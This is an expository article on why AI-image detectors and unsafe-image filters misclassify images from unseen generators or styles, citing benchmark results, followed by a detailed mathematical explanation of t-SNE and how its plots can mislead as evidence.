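Outside the laboratory, a new style usually comes with a new source of images, which also brings different subjects, file formats and image sizes. Detectors of AI-generated images and filters that block sexual, violent or hateful pictures both face such changes. People depend on these classifiers, and the images they process vary in ways no experimenter planned. But because several things change at once, it is hard to trace a drop in accuracy to one cause.

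### How "real" becomes a catch-all

A detector sorts images into "real" and "fake". The correct label depends on where an image came from, not what it depicts, and the useful evidence is often invisible. For example, many generators enlarge a small image in steps, which can leave a faint regular pattern in the pixels. Here, an unseen style is the look of a generator missing from the training data, including such traces.

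Suppose all the fakes in the training data come from one generator, whose pattern has strength $t=1$ in its own images and $t=0$ in photographs. A linear classifier can learn the score $10t-5$, which gives the generator's images a 99.3% probability of being fake and photographs a 0.7% probability. An image from a second generator that doesn't leave this pattern also has $t=0$, so the classifier gives it a 99.3% probability of being real, although the score doesn't measure any feature typical of photographs. The second generator may leave a different pattern, but the classifier has learned nothing about it, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, and the input for this pattern was zero in every training image.

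In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), Ojha, Li and Lee found errors of this kind in a detector that other researchers published in 2020. The detector was a ResNet-50 trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs were the leading image generators before diffusion models. In the table, CycleGAN and GauGAN are also GANs, the next two generators are diffusion models, and the last is an open version of DALL-E. The last two columns show the average of the accuracies on real and generated images.

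| Test generator | Real images correct | Generated images correct | 2020 detector, average | Nearest neighbours, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 93.5% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% | 79.3% | 97.1% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% | 51.3% | 91.3% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% | 51.9% | 71.1% |
| DALL-E mini | 99.6% | 4.9% | 52.3% | 81.5% |

The detector's average of about 50% on the newer generators did not come from guessing. It called almost every image real.

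The nearest-neighbour method uses a CLIP encoder that was not trained to tell real images from fake ones. It stores the feature vectors of the ProGAN images and photographs, finds the nine stored vectors closest to a new image, and takes the majority label. Its accuracy over all 19 test sets was 84.3%, compared with 64.7% for the 2020 detector. When Ojha and colleagues trained the CLIP encoder itself to separate ProGAN images from photographs, accuracy was only 60.6%. The network and its pretraining were the same, so this is good evidence that training the encoder on one generator caused much of the problem.

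Part of the failure came from the threshold between "real" and "fake". Choosing the best threshold for each test set raised the 2020 detector's average accuracy from 64.7% to 76.3%, and its accuracy on latent diffusion images from 51.3% to 63.2%. Its scores therefore still partly separated real images from unseen fakes.

Ojha and colleagues looked for the cue by subtracting a blurred copy from each image, averaging the remaining detail over 2,000 images and calculating its frequencies. Images from two GANs had a clear repeated pattern that was missing from diffusion images and photographs. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned to look for this pattern. The evidence is consistent with that explanation, but they inferred the shortcut from the detector's errors and the image frequencies. A direct test would remove the pattern from GAN images, or add it to photographs, and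 check whether the detector's classifications changed.

Their t-SNE plot of the detector's features shows one dense cluster of ProGAN images and a looser one that mixes photographs with diffusion images. The detector's errors correspond to where the diffusion images lie, which cannot be inferred from the tightness of the ProGAN cluster.

### Compression and image size as shortcuts

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed more directly in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors use file compression as a shortcut. They studied GenImage, a benchmark that combines ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, which lose some detail when compressed, while the generated images are PNG files, which lose none.

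A ResNet-50 detector trained on GenImage's photographs and Midjourney images classified 80.5% of a set of face photographs as real when the photographs had never been compressed. The figure rose to 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. The detector was treating compression itself as a sign that an image was real, since photographs have no generator traces for compression to erase.

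Image size was a second shortcut. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images in their training data. Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on real and generated images with matching compression and similar sizes. A ResNet-50's average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, with less than a quarter of the original training data. The researchers also compressed the PNG test images for the new detectors, so the gain may not come entirely from better training.

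Compression probably does not explain why the 2020 detector failed on diffusion images. Grommelt and colleagues list the test data of Ojha and colleagues among the datasets whose real photographs are JPEGs and whose fakes are PNGs. A detector that used compression would have done well on such data. The difference in format may, however, have helped the nearest-neighbour method.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, isolated the effect of compression in a small experiment. They fitted linear classifiers on frozen CLIP features, a design that Ojha and colleagues had also proposed, using 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX. One classifier trained with random compression of both classes, one with compressed photographs only, and one with compressed fakes only. If $C(x)$ is the probability that a classifier gives to "fake" and $T$ is compression, the score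 shift is

$$\Delta(x)=C(T(x))-C(x)$$

If compression only destroys evidence, it moves the classifier's scores for both classes towards 0.5. The average shifts might then be $+0.2$ for photographs and $-0.2$ for fakes, which sum to zero. If the classifier associates compression with real images, both shifts are negative and do not cancel. Ricker and colleagues therefore measure bias as the absolute value of this sum, averaged over compression levels, on a scale from 0 to 2. The bias was 0.05 with random compression of both classes, 1.06 with compressed photographs and 0.88 with compressed fakes. A frozen encoder therefore does not prevent this shortcut.

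An ordinary robustness test, which compresses real and fake images equally, gave similar results for the two biased classifiers, even though they made opposite errors.

These biases also affect how far published scores can be trusted. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which all the photographs used one set of JPEG settings and all the fakes another, so a program could separate the classes without reading any pixels. *Stay-Positive* (2025) found that two existing detectors associated WEBP, another compressed format, with real images.

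But compression does not explain all the differences between generators. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) corrected for file format and still found large gaps. One method scored 0.90 on BigGAN images but 0.40, below the chance level of 0.5, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. This method was not trained on real and fake images, so it could not have learned a shortcut from them.

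One remedy is to make each fake from a real photograph, so that the two match in content and format. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) did this with Stable Diffusion in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* and reported better results across 27 generators. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) argues that detectors trained on such pairs can still rely too much on traces left by the method that made the fakes.

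### New generators in 2025 and 2026

Detectors now generally do well on the generators in the 2023 tests, but less well on newer ones. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports 97.3% average accuracy on Ojha and colleagues' benchmark for a detector trained only on ProGAN images and photographs.

In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, including GPT-Image-2 and Midjourney V7, and matched them with as many real images. They tested 15 published detectors without retraining them, and the best was 55.4% accurate. Eleven detectors recognised more than 90% of the real images but at most 12% of the generated ones, the same pattern as in 2023. Ojha and colleagues' linear classifier on frozen CLIP features did no better overall, at 52.9%, but its errors were split about evenly between real and generated images.

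This time, no detector exceeded an average precision of 59.2%, and random scores would get about 50%. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, regardless of the threshold, so changing the threshold would not have helped much.

Ding and colleagues matched real and generated images by topic and image size and saved them all as high-quality JPEGs, so simple differences in format or subject are unlikely to explain the results. However, they cropped and resized the real images, while the generators produced images at the final size. A detector trained on this collection could therefore still learn traces of resizing.

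Retraining on 12,660 of the images raised the 2020 design's score from 52.8% to 84.8%, so the design had not been the main limit. A new detector by Ding and colleagues reached 88.5%. However, these tests used the same 26 generators as the training data. On two other collections, which include some unseen generators, the new detector scored 69.8% and 68.3%.

The catch-all class can also change to "fake". After retraining, a detector called LTD recognised 94.0% of the generated images in one of these collections but only 9.9% of the real ones. The explanation based on one generator's traces therefore does not cover every failure.

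Results are better in some other tests. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) trained five detectors on the same data and tested them on 14 generators released after December 2024. The probability that a detector scored a random fake above a random real image averaged between 82.5% and 93.4%. This measure does not depend on a threshold, so the detectors might still make many errors at a threshold fixed in advance. According to *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026), the main practical risk is that a detector passes AI-generated art as human work.

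#### Narrow features and poor generalisation

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, attribute detectors' failure on unseen fakes to features that vary in too few directions. In their t-SNE plot, the fakes from training form one cluster, while real images and unseen fakes form another. Two directions account for nearly all the variation in the detector's features. Their method, Effort, freezes the main directions of a pretrained network's weights and trains only the rest, which keeps the features more varied.

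Neural collapse predicts that a two-class classifier needs only one direction, whichever cue it uses, so narrow features are not evidence of a shortcut. More varied features did not ensure good results. When Ding and colleagues retrained Effort on their images, it reached 70.3%, well below the 2020 design. They did not tune its settings for the new data, so the comparison may understate Effort's performance. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that narrow features are the main obstacle.

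Ding and colleagues also include t-SNE plots, in which real and generated images overlap more in one of the outside collections. They offer the plots as qualitative context and warn against using them to measure performance.

### Filters for unsafe images

Online platforms and image generators use filters to catch unsafe images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of these filters on 5,060 images from the web collection LAION-5B and 5,086 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. The researchers searched both sources with the same keywords for 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking, illegal activity, deception, political, health and spam. Three of the researchers labelled the images, with moderate agreement.

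Five filters were conventional classifiers, and three used vision-language models. Performance is given as the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. These are the results for sexual images:

| Filter | LAION-5B | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
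| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

MultiHeaded, the only conventional filter trained on AI-generated images, did better on them, as one would expect if training data were the cause. But the pattern is not consistent. The eighth filter, Q16, was trained on real-world images and does not cover sexual content. It scored lower on AI-generated images in five categories and higher in four. For shocking images, it scored 0.630 on real-world images and 0.836 on AI-generated ones.

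A filter's F1 score can also change with the share of unsafe images in the test set, even if the filter behaves the same way. A filter that catches 80% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones has an F1 score of 0.80 if half the images are unsafe, but 0.62 if a fifth are. Unsafe images made up 36% of the LAION-5B set and 44% of the AI-generated set, and the shares within a category may differ more. The two sources also differ in subjects, noise and complexity. They separate clearly in a plot of image features, but the plot does not show which of these differences affected the filters.

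#### The same pictures as oil paintings

Qu and colleagues found many artistic images and grids of small pictures among the filters' mistakes. To test whether these caused the errors, they took 40 sexual or violent photographs that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector or Q16 had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each photograph into an oil painting at six strengths, and arranged each one in grids of three sizes. After removing cases in which the content had changed, they had 17 photographs and 153 variations. The filters generally made more mistakes as the painting effect grew stronger and the grids larger.

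This experiment is much better evidence about style than the comparison between sources, because the subject stays the same. But the sample is small, and it contains only photographs that the filters had classified correctly, so accuracy could only fall. Stable Diffusion also leaves its own traces and may blur details, so a useful control would be to process the same photographs without asking for an oil painting. The experiment does not identify a shortcut, since the filters might have depended on skin texture, colour, lighting or something else.

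Oil painting may not have been an unseen style for all three filters. Qu and colleagues describe NudeNet as trained on real-world images, but their appendix lists drawings and hentai, a kind of pornographic cartoon, among its training data. NudeNet's errors on artistic images therefore cannot come simply from a lack of drawings in training.

They also fine-tuned LLaVA on most of their images, real-world and AI-generated. On a separate set of 800 AI-generated images, the fine-tuned model scored 0.675 and GPT-4V scored 0.577. A simple classifier on CLIP features, trained on the same images as LLaVA, reached 0.654, but another CLIP-based method scored only 0.500. Training on AI-generated images seems to help, but the result also depends on how the filter learns from them.

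## How t-SNE draws a plot and which distances it discards

Ding and colleagues printed t-SNE plots of detector features but warned against using them to measure performance, for reasons that follow from the algorithm's formulas. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It takes feature vectors and gives each image a position on a plane. It does not use class labels (authors colour the points afterwards), so a plot with one clump per colour does reflect something about the features, mostly which images are near neighbours and much less how far apart they are.

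### Neighbour probabilities and perplexity

t-SNE starts by turning distances between feature vectors into probabilities. For an image $i$ with feature vector $x_i$, the weight of another image $j$ as a neighbour is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The weight falls with distance along a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$, and the division makes the weights of all the neighbours of $i$ add up to 1.

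Each image has its own width, which depends on the perplexity $\kappa$. The user chooses $\kappa$, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that satisfies

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{j\neq i} p_{j|i}\log p_{j|i}\Big)=\kappa$$

If 30 neighbours share the weight equally and all other images have none, the left side is exactly 30. In practice the weights are unequal, and *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) describes them as a smoothed version of the $\kappa$ nearest neighbours.

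Suppose there are six images, three of dogs and three of elephants. The squared feature distance is 1 between any two images of the same animal and 9 between any dog and any elephant, so distances between the classes are three times as long as distances within them. With $2\sigma^2=4$, t-SNE assigns each dog a weight of 0.416 for each of the other two dogs and 0.056 for each elephant. The perplexity is 3.4, as if each image had 3.4 equally weighted neighbours.

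Because the widths adapt, the plot loses information about density. If a cluster lies far from all other points and doubles in size, its widths double too, and its neighbour probabilities stay the same. A loose class and a tight class can therefore look equally tight. In *t-viSNE*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) repeat a list of known pitfalls that includes this one. Two others on the list are that distances between clusters may mean little and that clusters can appear in random data.

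The weights need not be symmetric, since an isolated image has nearest neighbours that may themselves have much closer ones. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of images $n$:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

### Arranging the points on the plane

For positions $y_i$ on the plane, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

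This is the t-distribution that t-SNE is named after. It has a heavy tail, so similarity falls slowly with distance. At a distance of 3, $1/(1+3^2)$ is 0.1, while the Gaussian $e^{-3^2}$ is about 0.0001. A plane has much less room than a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the heavy tail lets moderately distant points spread out instead of crowding together.

The algorithm then moves the points to make the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$ as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

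$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\,\big(\log p_{ij}-\log q_{ij}\big)$$

which is zero only if all the pairs match. Separating near neighbours is expensive. A pair with $p=0.1$ and $q=0.01$ adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair with $p=0.01$ and $q=0.1$ contributes $-0.023$, so placing two unrelated images close together costs something only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and other pairs then get less.

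Gradient descent moves each point in the direction

$$\sum_{j\neq i}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{y_j-y_i}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

Two points attract each other if they are less similar on the plane than in feature space, and repel each other if they are more similar. The standard method starts from random positions close to the centre. For the first part of the run, called early exaggeration, it multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant, which strengthens the attraction and pulls neighbours into tight groups that can still move past each other. According to *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017), the original paper used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and van der Maaten's widely used 2014 version uses 12 for 250 steps.

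The best plot for the six images can be calculated exactly. It puts all three dogs on one point and all three elephants on another, $\sqrt{e^2-1}\approx 2.5$ away. Every $q_{ij}$ then equals its $p_{ij}$, so the divergence is zero. The dogs share a point in this plot even though their feature vectors were a distance of 1 apart.

The gap between the classes depends on the perplexity as well as the features. For the same images, setting $2\sigma^2=2$ lowers the perplexity from 3.4 to 2.3 and widens the gap from 2.5 to 7.3.

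### A constant that cancels out

The dogs' spread disappears because t-SNE ignores any constant that is part of every squared distance. Let $D_{ij}$ be the squared distance between images $i$ and $j$, and add $C$ to all of them. The neighbour weights become

$$\frac{e^{-(D_{ij}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-(D_{ik}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}}
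=\frac{e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

At each width, the factor containing $C$ cancels, so the weights stay the same. The perplexity search therefore ends at the same $\sigma_i$. The rest of the algorithm uses only these weights, so the same starting positions lead to the same plot.

The table shows the effect of adding 1,000 to every squared distance in the six-image example. An image's silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to its own class and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other class. The score is close to 1 when classes form strong clusters and close to 0 when they are not separated.

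| | Original features | After adding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a class | 1 | 1,001 |
| Squared distance between classes | 9 | 1,009 |
| Ratio of the distances | 3 | 1.004 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| Within-to-between ratio | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| Best t-SNE plot | two points, 2.5 apart | two points, 2.5 apart |

To construct feature vectors with the new distances, one can give each image its own extra feature that equals $\sqrt{500}\approx 22.4$ for that image and zero for all others. Any two images then differ by 22.4 in two extra features, which adds $500+500=1{,}000$ to their squared distance.

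Adding the same number to every squared distance does not change the order of the neighbours, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would make the same predictions for these six images. A final layer could also ignore the extra features and still separate dogs from elephants. The two groups in the plot are therefore real, but the plot cannot show that images within each group are now almost as far from each other as from images in the other group.

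#### How far this applies to real features

Adding exactly the same amount to every squared distance between $n$ points requires $n-1$ dimensions. A ResNet-18 has only 512 features, so a plot of 2,000 images cannot come from a dataset shifted exactly in this way. An approximate shift is easier to produce. Suppose random noise in 2,000 further features adds 10 to each squared distance on average. The added amount varies by only about 0.3 from pair to pair, so squared distances of 1 and 9 become roughly 11 and 19. The ratio of the distances falls from 3 to 1.3, but the plot should change little.

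Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, saw this pattern in samples from two Gaussian clusters. As they raised the number of dimensions from 250 to 4,000, the distances between points became more equal, but the plots looked much the same. Xu and Liu found that within-class spread in image encoders kept growing in directions that do not separate the class means, and t-SNE may similarly hide much of that spread.

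Many people first reduce the features with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. After this step the constant no longer cancels exactly, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with very different cluster strength that produced similar plots.

### Weak clusters, unstable plots and hidden outliers

Bergam and colleagues use the cancelling constant to prove that, for any dataset divided into clusters and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times as large and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. A possible plot is any arrangement in which the forces on every point balance. Even a perfectly clustered plot, with a silhouette score of 1, can be the best plot for data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They prove similar results for two other measures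 of cluster strength.

They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of gene activity in 2,638 blood cells. The impostor's clusters were far weaker than the original's, but the two plots were almost indistinguishable.

Their other main theorem concerns stability. Multiplying all distances by a constant does not change the plot either, since the widths grow in proportion. Combining the two operations can make all the distances in a dataset nearly equal without changing its plot, so every plot t-SNE can produce for $n$ points can also come from data with nearly equal distances. Bergam and colleagues showed with 200 points that two such datasets can have squared distances within 1% of each other and still give completely different plots.

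These changes are specially constructed, and random changes of 1% would rarely turn one chosen plot into another. But distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal, so small systematic differences between them may greatly affect the plot.

#### Adding a single point

Adding one point to a dataset can make its clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters until they added one point at the mean of the data.

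In so many dimensions, the overall mean is the nearest neighbour of almost every point. If the variance is 1 in each dimension, two points from the same cluster have a squared distance of about 4,000, but each is only about 2,000 from its cluster's mean. Its squared distance from the overall mean is only slightly larger if the clusters are not far apart. The added point therefore takes much of the weight that had connected the members of each cluster. The clusters remained visible in a PCA plot.

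#### Extreme outliers

Bergam and colleagues also prove that no t-SNE plot can show an extreme outlier as extreme. If a plot has many points and all but one of them span a width of at least 1 unit, the gap between the remaining point and the others can be at most about 3.3 times that width, however far away the point was in the original data.

The limit comes from the neighbour weights. An outlier's neighbour weights add up to 1, as every point's do, so at least $1/(2n)$ of the total similarity always connects it to the other points. If the outlier were very far away on the plane, its similarity to them there would be lower than this, and attraction would pull it back.

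In practice the gaps were much smaller than the theorem allows, rarely more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate. Similarly, a group of sketches could lie far outside the range of the photographs in feature space without looking like outliers in a t-SNE plot.

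### What t-SNE does well

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that cancelling a constant can also be useful. If irrelevant variation adds about the same amount to every squared distance, t-SNE removes most of its effect and can reveal clusters that don't appear with other methods.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that t-SNE makes sufficiently well-separated clusters visible. Their theorem requires distances within each cluster to be similar and distances between clusters to be somewhat larger. With high probability, t-SNE with early exaggeration then produces a plot in which any two points in the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point in another cluster.

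The required separation can be small relative to the clusters' radius. For Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, the distance between their means has to grow only a little faster than $d^{1/4}$, while their radius grows as $d^{1/2}$. Suppose two clusters in 10,000 dimensions have means 50 apart and a variance of 1 in each dimension, which gives each a radius of about 100. Squared distances between points are about 20,000 within a cluster and 22,500 between clusters, so the distances themselves differ by only about 6%. Arora and colleagues show an example in which t-SNE separated ten clusters whose means are half a radius apart, while a random projection and a PCA plot merged them.

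Linderman and Steinerberger had already proved that during early exaggeration, the points of each well-defined cluster contract exponentially fast into a small ball. They did not prove that different clusters stay apart, but they argued that two are extremely unlikely to end up in the same place. In a test with 10,000 handwritten digits, early exaggeration did essentially all of the clustering, and the later steps only rearranged the result.

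These theorems show that strong clusters in the data produce visible clusters in the plot. They do not rule out visible clusters when the data has no strong ones, so they are compatible with the results of Bergam and colleagues.

They also cover only the early phase of the algorithm, called early exaggeration. In experiments for *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) found that the plot after this phase differed considerably from the final one. They also point out that the theory usually sets the exaggeration factor in proportion to the number of points, whereas standard software uses 12. This matters less for Linderman and Steinerberger's result, which depends on the factor multiplied by the step size. Linderman and Steinerberger estimate that the usual factor of 12 and step size of 200 are large enough for up to about 20,000 points.

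#### The best plot and the one the software finds

Li and Mossel prove that if more than three points are all equally far apart, the best plot on a plane puts them all in the same place. This is because a constant subtracted from every squared distance cancels, and subtracting the common squared distance leaves identical points. With a fixed width $\sigma$, nearly the same happens to many random points on a high-dimensional sphere.

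Real runs rarely end at the best possible plot, because gradient descent stops at any arrangement where the forces balance. Haridas and Murray argue that data symmetric around a centre have infinitely many such arrangements, some with clusters that the data do not contain. Their main result depends on two unproved conjectures. They also observed that a plot with lower divergence can show the clusters less well, so choosing the run with the lowest divergence does not reliably solve the problem.

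Random starting positions can distort even simple shapes. When Linderman and Steinerberger applied standard t-SNE to points along a straight line, parts of the line became tangled during the early phase and never separated. They recovered the line by using a much larger exaggeration factor with a small step size.

#### A user study

People find real clusters more easily with t-SNE than with most alternatives. In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used 12 methods to plot eight datasets and asked 60 people to circle the clusters. All points were grey, so colour could not reveal the classes. With t-SNE, 85.34% of the points people circled belonged to the matching class, and people found 84.99% of all the points. UMAP, a related method, scored about 89% on both measures. These two methods significantly outperformed the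 other ten.

However, Xia and colleagues chose datasets whose classes were visibly separate in at least one method's plot. Another 20 people, who knew the number and sizes of the classes, had chosen the best perplexity for each dataset. The study therefore shows that t-SNE helps people find real clusters, but it did not test how often they see false ones. Linear methods were better than nonlinear ones such as t-SNE for picking out the densest cluster, as expected if t-SNE evens out density.

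### Jumps in the map

A plot of separate clusters can also hide images whose features lie between two classes. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) studied where t-SNE places such images. t-SNE has no formula for adding a new image to an existing plot, so they defined one, called the leave-one-out map. It keeps all the existing points fixed, adds one new feature vector $x$, and places it on the plane where the part of the loss involving the new point is smallest.

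This works only if adding a point hardly moves the others. In tests on simulated data, images and gene activity, the positions changed by about 3% to 7% overall. The assumption clearly fails for a point like the one Bergam and colleagues added at the mean, but it seems reasonable for ordinary images.

Liu and colleagues sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clusters. They moved an extra point in a straight line from one cluster's centre to the other's and tracked its position on the t-SNE plot. Its plotted position jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way. t-SNE can therefore place two nearly identical feature vectors in different clusters and make each appear to be a clear member of its own.

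Their analysis explains the jump. Suppose the two clusters are centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ on the plane and are far apart. The new point has position $y$, and its similarity to the points of the two clusters is $p_0+\epsilon$ and $p_0-\epsilon$. Near the middle, the force on it is approximately

$$\frac{y_\parallel-y_\perp}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}+\frac{\epsilon\,\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

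where $y_\parallel$ is the part of $y$ along the line between the clusters and $y_\perp$ is the part at right angles to it. The force pulls the point onto the line but pushes it away from the midpoint, so it cannot stay there. A tiny $\epsilon$ decides which cluster it joins.

At a low perplexity of 5, the same kind of data instead broke into many small, meaningless clumps. With so few neighbours, the loss has many local minima where a point can get stuck. Liu and colleagues measured how sensitive each point's position was to tiny changes in its features. As the perplexity rose, the highest sensitivities fell quickly and then levelled off. They recommend a perplexity near where the levelling off begins, because a much higher one can merge real clusters.

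#### Texture images among the deer

Liu and colleagues also tested images from outside the training distribution. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to compute features for 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes. They then plotted all 3,000 together with a perplexity of 100. Some textures ended up inside the compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles, where a viewer without labels could easily have mistaken them for members of those classes.

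In the original feature space, these textures resembled both the CIFAR-10 images and the other textures. The encoder had therefore placed them partway towards a class, but t-SNE made them look certain to belong to it.

To find such points, Liu and colleagues defined a perturbation score. They shift an image's feature vector by a fixed distance forwards and backwards along each of the three main directions of variation, and the score is the largest resulting movement on the plot. An image near a jump gets a high score because a moderate shift can send it to another cluster.

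They evaluated the score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen texture scores higher than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image in the same cluster. Suppose two textures score 9 and 3 and two CIFAR-10 images score 5 and 1. The texture scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

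The perturbation score's average AUROC over the three clusters was also 0.75. Two general methods for detecting outside images, kernel PCA and a one-class support vector machine, reached 0.698 and 0.410. The score is useful as a warning, but it ranks a quarter of the pairs wrongly. It is also slow, and its exact form takes 35 seconds per image on a laptop. Using approximations and skipping points unlikely to score highly reduces this to about half a second.

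The classifier's predicted class probabilities show some of the uncertainty that the plot leaves out, and checking them takes less computation. In the three clusters, the uncertainty of these probabilities had correlations of 0.49, 0.58 and 0.64 with the perturbation score.

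## How t-SNE plots are read as evidence about unseen styles

t-SNE can exaggerate weak clusters and pull outside images into existing ones, so a plot of an unseen style supports fewer conclusions than authors tend to draw from it. Authors usually show two plots, one for ordinary training and one for a new method, and point to tighter or better separated classes in the second. They normally also include a table of accuracies, so it is worth checking whether a claim rests on the table or the plot.

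### Four published figures

Chang and colleagues plotted the held-out styles of PACS to explain how DISPEL, their feature-masking method, works. *Frequency Decomposition to Tap the Potential of Single Domain for Generalization* has plots of sketches and paintings for networks trained on photographs. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, trained networks on simulated radar images of military vehicles and plotted the simulated images together with real ones, which look different. The fourth figure, from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, shows photographs of cats and automobiles like those in training, so it contains no unseen style. In all four figures, colours mark the classes.

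| Figure | Images plotted | Features plotted | Points | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | One held-out style per panel | Feature vectors without and with masking | Not stated | Paintings 83.7%, sketches 83.4% | Paintings 87.1%, sketches 85.2% |
| *Frequency Decomposition* | Unseen sketches or paintings | Layer not specified | Up to 150 per class | Sketches 42.02%, paintings 54.43% | Sketches 74.10%, paintings 66.41% |
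| Kim and colleagues | Simulated training images and unseen real ones | Last convolutional layer | Not stated | 52.45% | 94.69% |
| *Introduction to Computer Vision* | Test photographs of the training kind | The 16 features before the final layer | All test images | Untrained network, not stated | 86.5% |

Chang and colleagues observe that masking makes each class more concentrated. They argue that this shortens the boundaries between classes, so fewer images have an uncertain class and accuracy rises. The table supports the claim that the method works, since accuracy rose on all four PACS styles, by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. The evidence for their explanation is mostly the t-SNE plots, for which they give no perplexity, seed or number of points.

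*Frequency Decomposition* shows t-SNE plots for sketches and paintings, chosen as the styles with the largest and smallest improvement. But in its results table, the smallest improvement is on cartoons, at 10.3 points compared with 12.0 on paintings. Cartoons are also the only style on which an earlier method did slightly better, and the paper includes no plot for them.

They claim that ordinary training neglects useful cues in some frequency bands. A separate experiment supports this much more directly than the plots. They split photographs into six frequency bands and trained one network on each. Each network reached between 80% and 97% accuracy on its own band, while a network trained on the unfiltered photographs did considerably worse on the separate bands. They also trained several reduced versions of their method, whose accuracy on sketches ranged from 33% to 68%. t-SNE plots of these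 versions would have tested whether tighter clusters go with higher accuracy.

The radar figure has a better design because it shows training images and unseen images together, with a different symbol for each, so a viewer can see whether real tanks land near simulated tanks. Kim and colleagues trained on 806 simulated images of ten vehicle types and tested on 539 real ones. Their method adds noise to the simulated images and randomly changes the brightness statistics of the background. They conclude from the plot that the real images are clearly separated by class, apart from a few misclassified points, which would be about 29 images at 94.69% accuracy.

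The accuracies are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points for ordinary training. Each t-SNE panel shows one network, and the researchers do not say which run it came from. Their tests of partial methods are better evidence than the plots about what caused the gain. Strong noise alone gave 61.84% accuracy and randomising the background alone gave 90.22%, so most of the gain seems to come from randomising the background.

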